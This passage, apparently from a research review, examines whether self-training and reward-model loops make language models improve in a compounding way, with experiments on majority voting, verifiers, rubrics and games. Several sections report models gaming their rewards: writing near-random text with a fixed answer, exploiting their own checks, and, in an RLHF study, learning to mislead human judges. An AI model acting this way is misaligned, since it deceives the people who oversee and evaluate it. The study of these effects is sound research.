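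*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that trained models solved more problems than their original models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. This held across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. During training, the score with one attempt rose while the score with 256 attempts fell.

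A model with many attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to problems it rarely solved. Of 25 such problems in a set of school mathematics questions, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain correct programs, which have to pass a whole set of tests. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

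The main reply to Yue and colleagues comes from an experiment with longer training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for thousands of steps on a wide mix of tasks, limiting how far it could move from a reference model and periodically resetting that reference. According to the summary in Strozzi's *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), the trained model did better than the original at every number of attempts. It also solved problems that the original never solved, and graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in its training set. If this summary is right, the reversal that Yue and colleagues found may be due to shorter or narrower training.

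But a model may be able to solve a problem even if it failed every attempt in a test. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained model twice on competition mathematics, with 128 attempts per problem in each test. In the second test, it solved 7 of the 25 problems it had failed completely in the first. Someone who mistook the second set of results for a trained model's would have concluded that training had taught it to solve seven new problems. Failing all 128 attempts shows only that the success rate is probably below 2.3 per cent. Chance could therefore explain a rise from no successes to one, but not from none to nearly all.

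Xu and colleagues then compared ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds. Of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, distillation from a stronger model improved performance on 8 to 11, while three forms of self-training improved it on none, one or two. Some of the self-training used only solutions that matched an answer key, so unreliable verdicts can't fully explain the gap. On the ten problems the untrained model had never solved, the results were too uncertain to tell the methods apart.

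By 2026, there was fairly consistent evidence that short self-training mostly amplifies abilities a model already has. It was less clear what long training can do, and some researchers still report gains beyond those abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), for example, argues that training with a curriculum can produce such gains.

AlphaZero shows that a training loop can exceed the abilities of its starting model. Its network started with random weights and would essentially never have played a whole game at master level in that state, however many games it played. It reached that level through many small improvements, with search supplying better moves at each stage. Ordinary RLVR has no such search, so it depends on the model producing a success by itself.

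Amplification can also have large effects on longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95 per cent, the model will complete the task 36 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for practical purposes its ability to do the whole task is new. So even if RLVR only amplifies, its gains could still matter a great deal in a research loop.

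### Gains from one round to the next

Studies in the amplification dispute compare a model before and after training. They don't show whether the gains compound, because a loop could add new abilities once and then stop. The experiments by Strozzi and by Qi and colleagues are more useful here because they measure successive rounds.

Strozzi trained a 4-billion-parameter model using a perfect verifier and no stronger model as a teacher. The model saw two examples of a text transformation, such as turning full names into initials, and had to write a small program that performed it. To create each task, Strozzi generated a random program and ran it on sample inputs. Tasks are easy to produce this way, but working backwards from the examples to the program is hard. An interpreter ran the model's programs on further examples the model had not seen, and only programs that gave exactly the right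 output became training data for the next round.

Two results would have counted as signs of compounding in this experiment: gains that grow from round to round, or a trained model that solves more tasks with a few attempts than the original can solve with many. Only the first is compounding in the sense used here, since the second concerns new abilities. The experiment found neither. Over four independent runs, the share of easy tasks solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder tasks, the average gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. One run seemed to speed up slightly on the harder tasks, with a gain of 3.2 points followed by one of 3.9, but the four-run average did not show this pattern.

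Strozzi also found the reversal that Yue and colleagues had reported:

| Share of tasks solved | Easy, 8 attempts | Easy, 64 attempts | Hard, 8 attempts | Hard, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

With 64 attempts per task, the trained model solved fewer tasks than the original in all four runs, on both sets of tasks. The range of its output narrowed even though its training data had become more varied, with the number of different correct programs per solved task rising from 2.8 to 4.1. Variety in the training data is therefore a poor guide to variety in the model's output.

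Some of the narrowing may come from the way Strozzi ran the loop. Each round used only that round's data, and work on model collapse suggests that keeping earlier data helps preserve variety. The loop also gave the model no incentive to explore unlikely programs. Two rounds with one small model in one artificial language can't establish a general law, but they do provide a clear case in which the gains shrank even though every verdict was right.

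Qi and colleagues asked how much a model loses by judging its own answers instead of using an answer key. They used puzzles about a group of people, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, where the task is to work out who is who. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. The model judged each of its answers several times, and if the verdicts were consistent enough, the answer became an example of a good or bad solution. In a parallel experiment, an answer key supplied the verdicts.

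| Source of verdicts | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, every round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| The model, then the answer key | 31.0% | 40.7% | 53.2% | |
| The answer key, then the model* | 31.0% | 46.6% | 48.0% | |
| The answer key, both rounds* | 31.0% | 46.6% | 53.3% | |

*The second round used puzzles with four or five people.

Using its own verdicts, the model gained 9.7, 2.6 and 0.8 points over three rounds. These figures come from the best of four settings for how consistent the verdicts had to be. Under the other three, the third round lowered accuracy. Switching to the answer key in the second round added 12.5 points, so the model had plenty of room to improve and its own verdicts were limiting it. When the answer key supplied the verdicts in both rounds, the gains were larger but still shrank, from 15.6 to 6.7 points, even with harder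 puzzles in the second round.

In one important exception to the advantage of the answer key, a 12-billion-parameter model that revised its answers in response to its own criticism rose from 47.5 to 52.8 per cent, close to the 53.6 per cent it reached with the key. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the training with the key didn't include revisions. Still, it suggests that larger models may depend less on outside checking, at least for puzzles like these. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from judging its own answers and often got worse. When Qi and colleagues trained on a broader set of mathematics and science questions, many without answers a program could check, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test. They also found that judging its own answers made the model more accurate on single attempts but hardly changed how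 many problems it could solve in 32 attempts, which again looks like amplification.

A reliable signal is therefore enough for large gains, but these experiments neither establish nor rule out that it is enough for compounding. Strozzi's experiment ran for only two rounds and the one by Qi and colleagues for at most three, and neither let a better model improve the training method itself. That could happen in a research loop, for instance with an agent like AlphaEvolve, which uses an automatic score to search for better programs. But gains shrank even when every verdict was correct, so poor signals can't be the only obstacle, and giving research tasks a reliable score would not by itself make improvement compound.

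## Training experiments with the answer key removed

Researchers can measure what a training loop loses without a reliable outcome signal by taking a task that has an answer key and hiding the key during training. In this approach, called label-free training, the model's reward comes from its own output or another model's. The researchers then use the key to measure the model's accuracy, and often train a second copy with the key for comparison.

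### Three substitutes for the key

The most common substitute is a majority vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use it as follows:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each response and finds the most common one.
3. Of the 64 responses, 32 go into training. Each earns a reward of 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't.
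4. The model trains on these rewards, and the adjusted model casts the votes the next time the question comes up.

A better model may cast better votes, and better votes may train a better model, so in principle this loop could compound.

Another substitute is the model's own confidence. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses a measure called self-certainty, for which He and colleagues give the formula

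reward = average over all positions of KL(U ‖ p)

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next word, U gives every word in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how much the two differ. With a vocabulary of four words, the score is 0 if the model gives each word 25 per cent, 0.43 if it gives one word 70 per cent and the others 10 each, and 2.08 if it gives one word 97 per cent and the others 1 each. The score doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Confidence can also be used alongside majority voting. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) gave slightly higher rewards to the more confident responses among those that agreed with the majority, which raised a small model's average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2 points over voting alone.

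The reward can also come from a second model. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026), one model writes a response and a second model calculates the probability of each word given the words before it. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it is higher for text that the second model predicts well. Training therefore makes the first model write more like the second, much as distillation does.

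Gorbett and Shirazi tested their method on open-ended instructions, which have no answer key, and had two language models judge the responses. Trained models beat their untrained versions 52.5 to 71.4 per cent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. A model with half a billion parameters reached 63 per cent when it scored its own responses during training and 70 per cent when a larger model from another family scored them. The method may therefore work best when a better model is already available. Without a key, the experiment also can't reveal mistakes that the scoring model and the judges share.

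### Early gains

Training without labels can produce very large gains at first. Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions of one benchmark at a time, without the answers, then tested them on the same questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | 12.9 | 35.6 | 46.7 | 29.1 |
| After | 40.2 | 68.1 | 83.4 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 4.6 | 23.3 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
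| After | 10.0 | 32.3 | 63.7 | 34.1 |

The first three benchmarks test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. The Qwen model also improved on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose almost as fast as that of a copy trained with the real answers.

Label-free training can raise a model's accuracy above what the original model achieves by majority vote. He and colleagues report that the untrained Qwen model scored 50.8 per cent on one benchmark by majority vote over 1,024 responses per problem. After label-free training, its single responses averaged 68.1 per cent. If training had only made the model repeat its initial majority answers, as their theory predicts, its accuracy would have stopped at about 51 per cent. The majority answer must therefore have changed on some questions, probably because training on some questions improved its answers to others.

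Some of the gain seems to have little to do with mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues sorted MATH-500 by difficulty, an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model got 25.9 per cent of the easiest problems right and 36.3 per cent of the middle ones. A model limited only by its mathematical ability should do best on the easiest problems. After training, it got 71.2 per cent of the easiest problems right, and its average response to them fell from 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words) to 624. The untrained model probably got some problems wrong because its responses ran on until they hit the length limit, or because they didn't give the answer in the required form. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues also attributes early gains to learning the format.

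Voting can work on hard problems, where the majority is usually wrong, because most of the individual rewards can still be correct. On AIME, the vote was right on only 37 per cent of questions at the start of training, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 12, and eight attempts give 12 once, 5 twice and five other wrong answers once each. The vote picks 5, so the two attempts that gave 5 are wrongly rewarded and the one that gave 12 wrongly gets nothing. The other five attempts correctly get nothing, so five of the eight rewards are correct.

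Zuo and colleagues see this as the main reason the method works on hard problems, but the share of correct rewards makes the rewards look better than they are. In the example, the vote passes none of the right answers and two of the seven wrong ones, so Y, which in Rad and colleagues' theory is the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones, is negative. Training on this question alone would make the right answer rarer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for the explanation in whole batches of questions, examining whether the voting errors push the model in a common direction. If they don't, they may largely cancel out. According to the paper, it is unsettled when label-free training works.

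### Agreement on wrong answers

The early gains often don't last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, and tested it on three competitions not in the training set. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as in a run with the answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly twice the original model's accuracy and 75 per cent of the eventual accuracy of the run with the key. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen at most about 9,600 of the problems by then. Accuracy then fell steeply, while the run with the key kept improving slowly.

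The model's reward jumped at about the time its accuracy collapsed. It had begun writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Majority voting fully rewards this behaviour because all the responses agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel, and again answered 0. The model could still reason through these problems but had learned to ignore its results, and both responses received the maximum reward.

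He and colleagues tested whether other rewards avoid this outcome. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DAPO with five different rewards, tuning the settings for each. With majority voting as the reward, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of training with the answer key, then fell. With self-certainty, accuracy also declined slowly. The other three rewards failed in more distinctive ways. One was the probability of the whole response, which the model can raise by writing less. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a ten-word response scores 0.35 and a hundred-word response scores 0.00003. The other two averaged the model's confidence over the whole response, which led the model to add repetitive text.

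With the most stable settings He et al. could find for majority voting, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. They conclude that the limit is fundamental and that engineering can only delay collapse. The evidence supports this well for majority voting, but less so for self-certainty, which stayed stable under several settings without improving much. Training that stops improving the model can't compound either, but it does less damage than collapse.

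### What predicts and delays collapse

The best predictor of how long a run lasts is how good the model already is. He and colleagues trained seven models by majority vote and recorded when the share of correct rewards fell below 1 per cent, which happens when nearly all the responses agree on wrong answers. This took between 14 and 195 steps, and the models that lasted longest also tended to gain most from training with the answer key. Seven models are a small sample, but the pattern makes sense, because a model whose common answers are usually right can train on its own votes for longer. Size alone didn't help, as the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model stayed stable for longer than the 4-billion-parameter one.

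Sampling more responses per question didn't prevent collapse either. With 32 responses per question, the 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 it collapsed within 220. With eight or fewer, it was still stable after a full pass through the data. A larger sample identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, but it also pushes the model harder towards that answer when the answer is wrong.

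In runs of 600 steps, training on 512 or more problems caused collapse, while training on 32 or 128 didn't. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon settles on an answer to each problem, so all its responses earn the same reward and it has nothing left to learn from. On a large set, they suggest, the model keeps getting new problems on which agreement is rewarded, and giving one answer to everything becomes an easy way to earn that reward. Small sets therefore avoid collapse largely because learning stops, which makes them useful for a one-time improvement but not for a loop that is meant to continue.

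Shafayat and colleagues also tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find by testing the model on 1 per cent of the problems with their answers.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and became comparable to that of training with the key on the full set. Choosing the problems on which the original model's responses agreed most worked too, and doesn't require a key.
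- They had the original model vote once on every problem and kept those labels for the whole run. Training was much more stable, and the model did about as well as with continually updated votes.

The last result matters for compounding because it suggests that better votes added little to the improvement in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. If they had driven much of it, using the original votes throughout should have made the improvement much smaller. Zuo and colleagues did find that votes can improve during training, with voting accuracy rising along with the accuracy of single responses.

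Another remedy is to ask the same question in different words. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the model's answers to a rephrased question also count towards the reward. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes fell sharply during training, while that of votes with rephrasing stayed stable. Rephrasing should help with mistakes caused by a question's wording, but probably not with a misconception that persists across wordings.

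He and colleagues argue that a reward keeps working only if it comes from something other than the model's confidence or agreement. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote an expression and was then prompted to check that it used each number once and gave the right total. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own checking, and the share of correct rewards dropped. That share then recovered, and true accuracy kept rising throughout. A version of the model trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 per cent accuracy to more than 80. This is the best result here for a model judging itself, but checking a Countdown solution takes only simple arithmetic. Even with such an easy check, the version without instruction training succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

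### Gains that don't come from the reward

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reported that some models improved even when trained with random or wrong rewards. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any gain must come from something else, such as training bringing out habits the model already had. According to Gorbett and Shirazi's summary, the effect occurred in Qwen-Math models. Shafayat and colleagues used a Qwen-Math model for all their experiments, and Zuo and colleagues got their most striking results with the same model. In the table above, that model gained 23.8 points on average, while Llama gained 8.2.

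If a model improves with almost any reward, a voting run that matches the answer-key run for the first few hundred steps doesn't show that the votes were as informative as the key. The later divergence is better evidence of what the key adds. He et al. ran something close to a wrong-reward test when they trained their 1.7-billion-parameter model on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched the key, but accuracy on two competitions outside the training set still rose.

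A control with a random scoring model can show how much of the improvement comes from the reward. When Gorbett and Shirazi replaced their scoring model with one whose weights were random, the trained model still won 55.8 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version. With real scoring models, it won at least 59.2 per cent. Some of the gain therefore came from the reward, but for the weakest scoring models, more than half of the advantage over 50 per cent would have occurred with random scoring too.

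A model can also appear to improve when it hasn't changed, as the previous section's example from *Phantom Gains* showed. To measure how often this happens, Xu and colleagues gave an untrained model the same tests as the trained ones. With one response per problem on 200 mathematics problems, the untrained model seemed to learn six problems and forget nine between two tests. They had set it to always choose the most likely word, which should give identical responses. Most of the differences came from the server processing many requests at once. Sending the requests one at a time reduced the changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

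The previous section's example, in which the untrained model solved problems it had failed 128 times, came from a single pair of tests. Xu and colleagues had 11 such tests on 60 competition problems, which they could arrange into 110 before-and-after pairs. On average, the untrained model appeared to solve 17.6 per cent of the problems it had failed in the "before" test. Requiring two successes instead of one reduced this false rate to 5.8 per cent.

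They therefore combined the 11 tests into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem. For each problem, they used a statistical test to check whether the trained model's success rate was higher than chance could explain, correcting for testing many problems at once. To check the procedure, they left out each of the 11 tests in turn and treated it as if it came from a trained model. It found no improvements in any of them.

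| How the 8-billion-parameter model trained | Change in accuracy, points | Problems improved, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| On responses that matched its majority vote, three runs | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 |
| On responses that matched the answer key | +1.8 | 11 |
| On a stronger model's correct responses, three runs | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 |

Some of the gains from majority voting are therefore real, but they vary a lot between runs that differ only in their random seed. As the previous section reported, few of the gains were on problems the untrained model almost never solved. Training with the answer key did no better than the best voting run, so in this experiment, removing the key hurt performance less than lacking a stronger teacher. Training also made the model worse on some problems. On a separate set of 1,163 problems of intermediate difficulty, the model lost 88 that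 it had usually solved after training with voting and 106 after training with the key, while a typical comparison of untrained models showed 8 such losses. The study covers only three short rounds with one model, so longer training might give different results.

Xu and colleagues also used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning, as TTRL does. In all three runs, the model ended up repeating itself endlessly. In one run, the accuracy of the votes rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent just before the final collapse, and the responses agreed more often, so anyone monitoring the votes would have thought the training was going well.

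### From hidden answers to open questions

Researchers in these experiments hide the answer key from the model but can still use it themselves to choose settings, decide when to stop training and detect when a run has collapsed. Someone running the same loop on an open research question couldn't do any of this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the errors of a majority vote into sampling noise, which shrinks with more responses, and bias, where the model's most common answer would be wrong however many responses it gave. The paper points out that bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

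Voting also works relatively well on hidden-answer tasks because the model can often already reach the right answer. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. On the ten competition problems that Xu and colleagues' untrained model never solved, no self-trained model succeeded more than once in 128 attempts. An unanswered research question may be more like those ten problems than like the rest of the test.

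Voting also needs answers that a program can compare. *Learning on the Job* (2025) couldn't apply it to coding benchmarks, because two correct programs can look completely different. Research proposals are even harder to compare. If a program could group similar ones, a vote would favour the idea the model generates most often, so an original idea would usually lose. Confidence rewards and a second model's predictions can score any text, but they also favour text to which a model already assigns a high probability.

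Open research questions vary in how much they resemble these tasks. Gwak and Ritter note that many have no reference answer, even though people can check a proposed solution. For those questions, Countdown may be a better guide than majority voting, provided the model can check solutions correctly.

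## Training experiments with imperfect judges

Neither an answer key nor a majority vote can score an essay, a summary or a research proposal, so developers usually build a proxy evaluator and use its scores for training. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Developers then train a language model to get higher scores from the reward model. The reward model can grade far more responses than people could read, but its systematic errors affect the training each time they recur.

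### Over-optimization

To find out how long such training keeps helping, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a measure of true quality that they could apply many thousands of times. People were too expensive, so a large reward model took their place. Its scores counted as the truth by definition, and they called it the gold model. The experiment went as follows:

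1. A language model wrote pairs of responses to the same instruction, and the gold model marked the better one in each of 100,000 pairs.
2. Smaller reward models, the proxies, learned to predict these verdicts.
3. A language model was optimized against a proxy, either through reinforcement learning or by writing n responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest.
4. The gold model scored the results.

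The proxy's score kept rising with more optimization, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, a measure of how far apart they are. The gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) when keeping the best of n responses, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's flaws pull it down later. For the best of n responses, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the first formula gives:

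| Responses to choose from | 10 | 100 | 1,400 | 60,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true quality | 0.90 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then found that it held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better gold scores. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

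Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true quality mainly to responses that differ from those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where length helps. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the decline, because in the simplest model of noise, true quality rises more slowly than the proxy's score but never falls.

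A common remedy is to collect new comparisons periodically and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues analyze this approach by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Their formula then implies that if each round covers a distance s, it adds s(α − β log s) to true quality. The gain is the same every round, so improvement is steady but doesn't compound. For gains to grow, the proxies would have to get better from round to round, raising α or lowering β. The calculation also assumes that the gold model supplies fresh, correct verdicts each time, which is a strong outside signal.

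Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study, found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also fits this kind of training, with GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

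More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40 per cent. If K is larger than about log M, the extra optimization adds nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

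Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. The formula fitted well, though log M without the square root fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. Growth was similarly slow when noise changed about a third of the verdicts. But they selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a language model on the proxy's scores. Their theory also assumes that the pairs to compare are chosen in advance. A loop that picks the most informative comparisons as it goes might gain more information from each one.

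### When people are the judges

In these experiments, the gold model is right by definition, but people who compare responses can be wrong, and training may exploit their mistakes too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on answering questions about texts and writing programs, two tasks where the researchers could check correctness automatically. They trained a model with RLHF, then hired people to judge its answers from before and after training. They compared how often people approved answers with how often the answers were right. They also measured how often people approved wrong answers, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

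The study reports that on both tasks, training made the model more convincing to people than its gains in correctness justified. This is a serious problem for research, where a persuasive but mistaken argument can be hard to detect. Collecting more human verdicts wouldn't remove errors that most judges share. The judges also didn't improve as the model's answers became harder to judge.

### Models that judge themselves

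If the model is also the judge, an improvement in the model might improve the judge as well. *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues, proposed a loop of this kind:

1. The model writes several responses to an instruction.
2. The same model, prompted to act as a judge, grades them.
3. It trains to prefer the responses with high grades to those with low grades.
4. The new model writes and grades the responses in the next round.

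*Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, also from 2024, added a step in which the model evaluates its own judgements and trains on those evaluations too. This step trains the model to judge, but the evaluations come from the same model and may contain the same mistakes.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys training and prompting with written feedback. It says that self-criticism works worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, and that a model can't find an error through self-criticism if it lacks the relevant knowledge. The second point fits the earlier results on trivia questions.

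*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) tests more directly whether judging improves along with answering. Wu and Raghunathan trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on hard mathematics problems with an answer key until it stopped improving. On test problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, the trained model was right 10.8 per cent of the time. Despite this large gain in solving problems, it was only slightly better than the original model at checking these solutions.

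Self-criticism was more useful when it didn't determine the reward. Wu and Raghunathan continued training the same model by having it comment on its own solutions and revise them, and rewarded it only when the final answer matched the answer key. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 23.7 to 29.8 per cent. A mistaken comment does limited damage here because the model gets no reward if the comment leads to a wrong answer. The result supports using self-criticism to find better solutions, but not to replace the answer key.

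### Verifiers trained to find mistakes

Another approach is to train the verifier separately. A verifier can learn from an answer key whether a solution is wrong, but not where the mistake is. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics system that DeepSeek released in November 2025, therefore uses a second model, called a meta-verifier, to grade the verifier's comments. According to Wu and Raghunathan, the meta-verifier learned from human annotations of how good such comments were. The verifier can improve this way, but its improvement depends on people who can recognise good criticism.

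A meta-verifier had little effect in Wu and Raghunathan's own experiments. They didn't have access to DeepSeek's model and used GPT-5.2 instead, so the result is weak evidence of how well the original system works.

Their own method, self-trained verification, replaces the human annotations with reference solutions. It relies on the fact that finding a mistake is easier with a correct solution to compare against:

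1. A model attempts a problem.
2. A copy of the model sees the attempt together with a correct solution, and produces a verdict and comments.
3. A second copy sees only the problem and the attempt. Training makes its output resemble the first copy's, with an additional reward for correct verdicts.
4. In use, the second copy comments on new attempts without a reference solution. The model revises its work until the verifier accepts it or 20 rounds have passed.

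On problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at least once but in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, accuracy after the last round was 20.6 per cent with an untrained verifier and 27.4 per cent with a trained one. The difference was larger on science questions that the model had always failed. It got 1.5 per cent right without a verifier, 2.1 per cent with an untrained one and 21.0 per cent with a trained one. A 235-billion-parameter model got 8.0 per cent right, but it had no chance to revise its answers.

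Over successive revisions, the untrained verifier's scores rose while accuracy stayed flat, a pattern similar to over-optimization. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one accepted three to five times as many correct solutions.

Better judging also improved the model that wrote the solutions. Wu and Raghunathan took the model that had stopped improving with the answer key and trained it to revise its solutions using the new verifier's comments. Its first-attempt accuracy, without any comments, rose from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest problems and from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on the others. More training with the answer key alone produced no gain.

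This is the most promising result here for compounding, because training with a better verifier produced a better model where ordinary training had stalled. But it covers only one round, with a fixed verifier. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that the better model's attempts could be used to train a better verifier, which could then be used to train a still better model.

Besides measuring the final results, the answer key supplied the model's reward, and the verifier learned from correct solutions. Someone training a model to choose research directions would have neither an answer key nor correct solutions. Completed research might provide substitutes, since a verifier could learn to criticise old proposals by seeing how the projects turned out. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether their method works on tasks like this.

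### Grading against a rubric

Developers can write a rubric even for tasks that have no correct solution. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, uses rubric grades from a language model as the reward in reinforcement learning. The criteria for a research proposal might include naming a result that would count against its hypothesis and including a comparison with the best existing method.

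A rubric divides one large judgement into smaller ones, which can make grading more consistent. But a proposal can satisfy every item and still address a question that isn't worth answering. Whoever writes the rubric has to anticipate what will matter, which is especially difficult for original work.

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang et al.) compares creative-writing models trained with rubric graders to one trained with SpyRL, the paper's own method, which replaces the grader with a game. The model trained with Qwen3.5-27B as the grader lost to the SpyRL model in 59.3 per cent of comparisons on one benchmark and 56.2 per cent on another. When GPT-4o was the grader, the rubric-trained model won slightly more than half of the comparisons on both benchmarks.

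A better grader may therefore produce a better writer, but GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, which gives an obvious advantage to a model trained to score well with GPT-4o. The human evaluation in the same study didn't include the rubric-trained models. Grading the training run with GPT-4o also cost about $900, compared with about $200 for Qwen.

A fixed rubric and grader can't improve along with the model. A developer could replace the grader with a stronger one each year, but further gains would then depend on progress outside the training loop. Self-improvement could compound only if the training also made the models better graders.

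### Writing as a game with a checkable winner

SpyRL tries to train the judge without human verdicts or a stronger model. It turns an open task into a game in which players have to find a spy. For creative writing, it works as follows:

1. Five players, all copies of one model, receive a writing prompt. One of them, the spy, gets a version with 20 per cent of the text removed.
2. Each player writes a story.
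3. Each player reads all five stories and votes for the one it thinks the spy wrote.
4. As voters, players earn a reward for identifying the spy. As writers, they lose reward when others vote for them.

Training alternates between voting and writing. The program records which player is the spy, so it can check every vote exactly. A spy that writes a weaker story because it lacks information should attract more votes, so training should reward every player for writing well.

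The exact check applies only to the voters' rewards, because a writer's reward depends on the votes themselves. Let m be the votes a writer receives, c the average for the four players with the full prompt, and v the votes for the spy. If the two constants in the formula are set to 1, the rewards are

spy: −(v − c)

other writers: (v − c)/4 − (m − c)

Suppose the spy gets three votes, one fully informed writer gets two, and the other three get none. Then c is 0.5, and the rewards are −2.5 for the spy, −0.875 for the writer with two votes, and 1.125 for each of the others. That writer's reward is lower than the other three's only because of the two mistaken votes.

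Voters who never made mistakes would therefore give all four informed writers the same reward, so the rewards wouldn't show which of them wrote best. Informed writers' rewards can differ only when voters make mistakes, and those mistakes are useful only if voters tend to make them about worse stories.

In 100 games each of writing and summarization, Wang and colleagues found that players with more votes tended to rank lower when GPT-4o sorted the outputs by quality. This may be partly because the voters are instructed to look for shallow stories, weak narrative craft and a lack of creativity. These instructions act much like a rubric, so the game still relies on people's ideas of good writing.

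Both language models and people preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to those of its untrained version. GPT-4o preferred them 81.3 per cent of the time on one benchmark and 75.1 per cent on the other, and results with Gemini 3.5 Flash were similar. Ten PhD students who ranked stories without knowing which model wrote them preferred the trained model 80.0 and 85.0 per cent of the time. This agreement makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned to exploit one judge, although people and language models may favour the same kinds of prose.

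Wang and colleagues also tested whether the voters need to improve. They trained the model to write and solve mathematics problems in the same game, then measured its accuracy on a standard benchmark:

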